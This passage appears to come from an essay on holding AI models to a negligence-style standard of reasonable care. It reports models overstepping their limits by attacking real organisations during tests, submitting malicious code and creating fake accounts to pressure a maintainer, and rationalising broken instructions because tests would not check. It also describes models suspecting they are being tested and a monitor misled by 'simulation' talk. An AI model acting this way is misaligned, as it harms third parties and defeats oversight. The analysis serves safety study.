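| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No significant change in conduct |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never published the software by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the real target in 69% of replays |
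| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only reading information |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of replays. It took the next step about 45 percent of the time either way. Most of these replays started partway through a run, so the model may partly have been continuing what it was already doing. That could explain why it went on, but it would not make going on reasonable.

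One could also judge the models by their average record, as Diamantis proposes for AI in general. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, and the three incidents it first disclosed involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. But many of those runs may never have given the model a reason to leave the exercise, and nobody seems to know how often human testers attack the wrong company. Even with a comparable human figure, Koopman and Widen's objection would apply, because a tester cannot excuse one break-in by pointing to thousands of exercises that went well.

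### Knowing the standard without meeting it

A separate incident shows more directly that a model can recognize harmful conduct and still engage in it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

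*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that replayed the incident for AISI. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

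After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the scope of the test, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in circumstances where their own answers described doing so as harmful to real people. The gap between answers and conduct partly depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

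People don't always follow their own advice either. A doctor may skip a test that he would tell any student to order. Negligence law judges him by what he did, and what he teaches may even count against him, since it shows that he knew better. Researchers have compared models' opinions about reasonable conduct with people's, but such opinions are therefore poor evidence of how a model will act on a long and difficult task.

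Good conduct can be misleading too. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 8 percent or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but the main reason in its written reasoning was that practical obstacles stood in the way, which is weak grounds for trusting it where those obstacles are absent.

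Anthropic's newer models did much better, partly because they more often held back on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. They were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). The researchers therefore can't tell whether the models had become more careful or were acting carefully because they suspected a test. The opposite problem affects GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its results were fabricated, so its conduct may be a poor guide to how it would treat a target it took to be real.

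### One mistake, many copies

Even if the reasonable person is a good standard for one human worker, it may not suit a model, for several reasons. One is that a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and they tend to make the same mistakes. In the Opus 4.7 incident, all four runs mistook the same company for the target. Four human testers might have done so too, but it is more likely that one of them would have asked.

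Suppose a worker makes a certain error once in 10,000 tasks, and each error costs other people $2,000. At 500 tasks a year, the expected loss is $100 a year, so nobody would spend $50,000 to prevent it. A model with the same error rate that performs 10 million tasks a year will make the error about 1,000 times and cause $2 million of harm, so fixing it is clearly worth $50,000. If we compared the worker and the model only on single tasks, they would seem equally careful, and we would overlook the model's total harm, which is the strongest reason for fixing it.

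Hand's formula handles this well if a court applies it to the developer's decision about the fix. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that because developers can often correct an AI system with a remote update, which is far cheaper than recalling a car, the law should expect them to act quickly once they learn of a fault. The objection therefore seems to be a good reason to judge the developer as well as the model, rather than to abandon reasonable care.

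### The price of checking

Some precautions also take a model much less effort than they take a person. A model can reread its instructions in seconds without getting bored, and it can get a second opinion from a copy of itself that has not spent ten hours on the task. The copies that saw Mythos 5's evidence piece by piece interpreted it far better than the model did during the run. If a precaution takes almost no effort, Hand's formula requires it even against a small risk, so the standard of reasonable care may be stricter for a machine than for a person in the same position. But a copy's second opinion has limits, because the copy may miss the same things as the original.

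Asking a human takes more effort, since the human has to stop and think. People who receive hundreds of requests for approval are likely to stop reading them. Htin cites a 2016 study in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot toward a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A careful agent should therefore save its questions for actions that could do serious harm or that nobody could undo.

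Developers influence this balance when they train a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on deliberately impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The second was not given these tasks, and its training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, although it had done slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake. It did not find a definite cause of the model's biased reasoning, but a version trained on more such tasks later showed less bias.

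Penalizing a model for needless questions is sensible, just as an employer may reasonably discourage staff from asking about every detail. But the model may learn to avoid questions in general, including those a careful professional would certainly ask.

### Standards without damages

Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. An AI model owns nothing and cannot pay. Ayres and Balkin propose charging the people and companies behind it, who can then decide how much to spend on making it safer.

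This works only if the company responds by changing the model, but a company has more control over a model than an employer has over its staff. It can retrain the model, restrict its access or stop using it. The standard of care is also useful apart from compensation, because testers need some way to decide which conduct is acceptable before anyone gets hurt. Asking what a careful professional would have done is a fairly good one.

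But a model trained towards a vague standard may learn to give reasonable-sounding excuses if the grader rewards conduct that seems reasonable. Anthropic found mild cases of biased reasoning in about 2 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes. In the most common kind, the model recognized that it was breaking an instruction and argued that the tests would not check for this. The rate did not rise during training, so there is no clear sign that training was rewarding such excuses.

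Excuses can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions without seeing the model's reasoning. When it could read the reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that nothing harmful was happening. This supports Tindal's decision to judge Menlove by his conduct instead of his own opinion of it. But ignoring the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if the model had not written about the harm.

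### Fixed prohibitions beside the standard

A developer can also add fixed rules for cases where it doesn't trust the model's judgment, much as lawmakers require lights at night and leave the rest of driving to reasonable care. AISI had not given Mythos 5 explicit instructions of this kind. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed them.

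The experiments suggest that explicit prohibitions work much better than evidence of harm. A note from the operator completely stopped Opus 4.7. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs when it had only evidence that the maintainer was real. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is still far too many given that the instruction was unambiguous.

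Prohibitions can also become less effective as a task goes on. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it had come three turns earlier. Developers may therefore have to repeat a prohibition right before the relevant step, or enforce it with a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environment had been properly cut off from the internet.

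The wording of a prohibition also matters. Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, including clearly harmful cyberattacks that could cause substantial damage. Anthropic intends these prohibitions for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it is doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. A model can therefore escape the prohibition by estimating only a 5 percent chance that its target is real. A rule against touching any system the task doesn't name would avoid this weakness, because it applies whether or not the model thinks the system is real. It would sometimes stop a model from finding a legitimate solution that the testers forgot to authorize, but the model could ask them to authorize the missing system.
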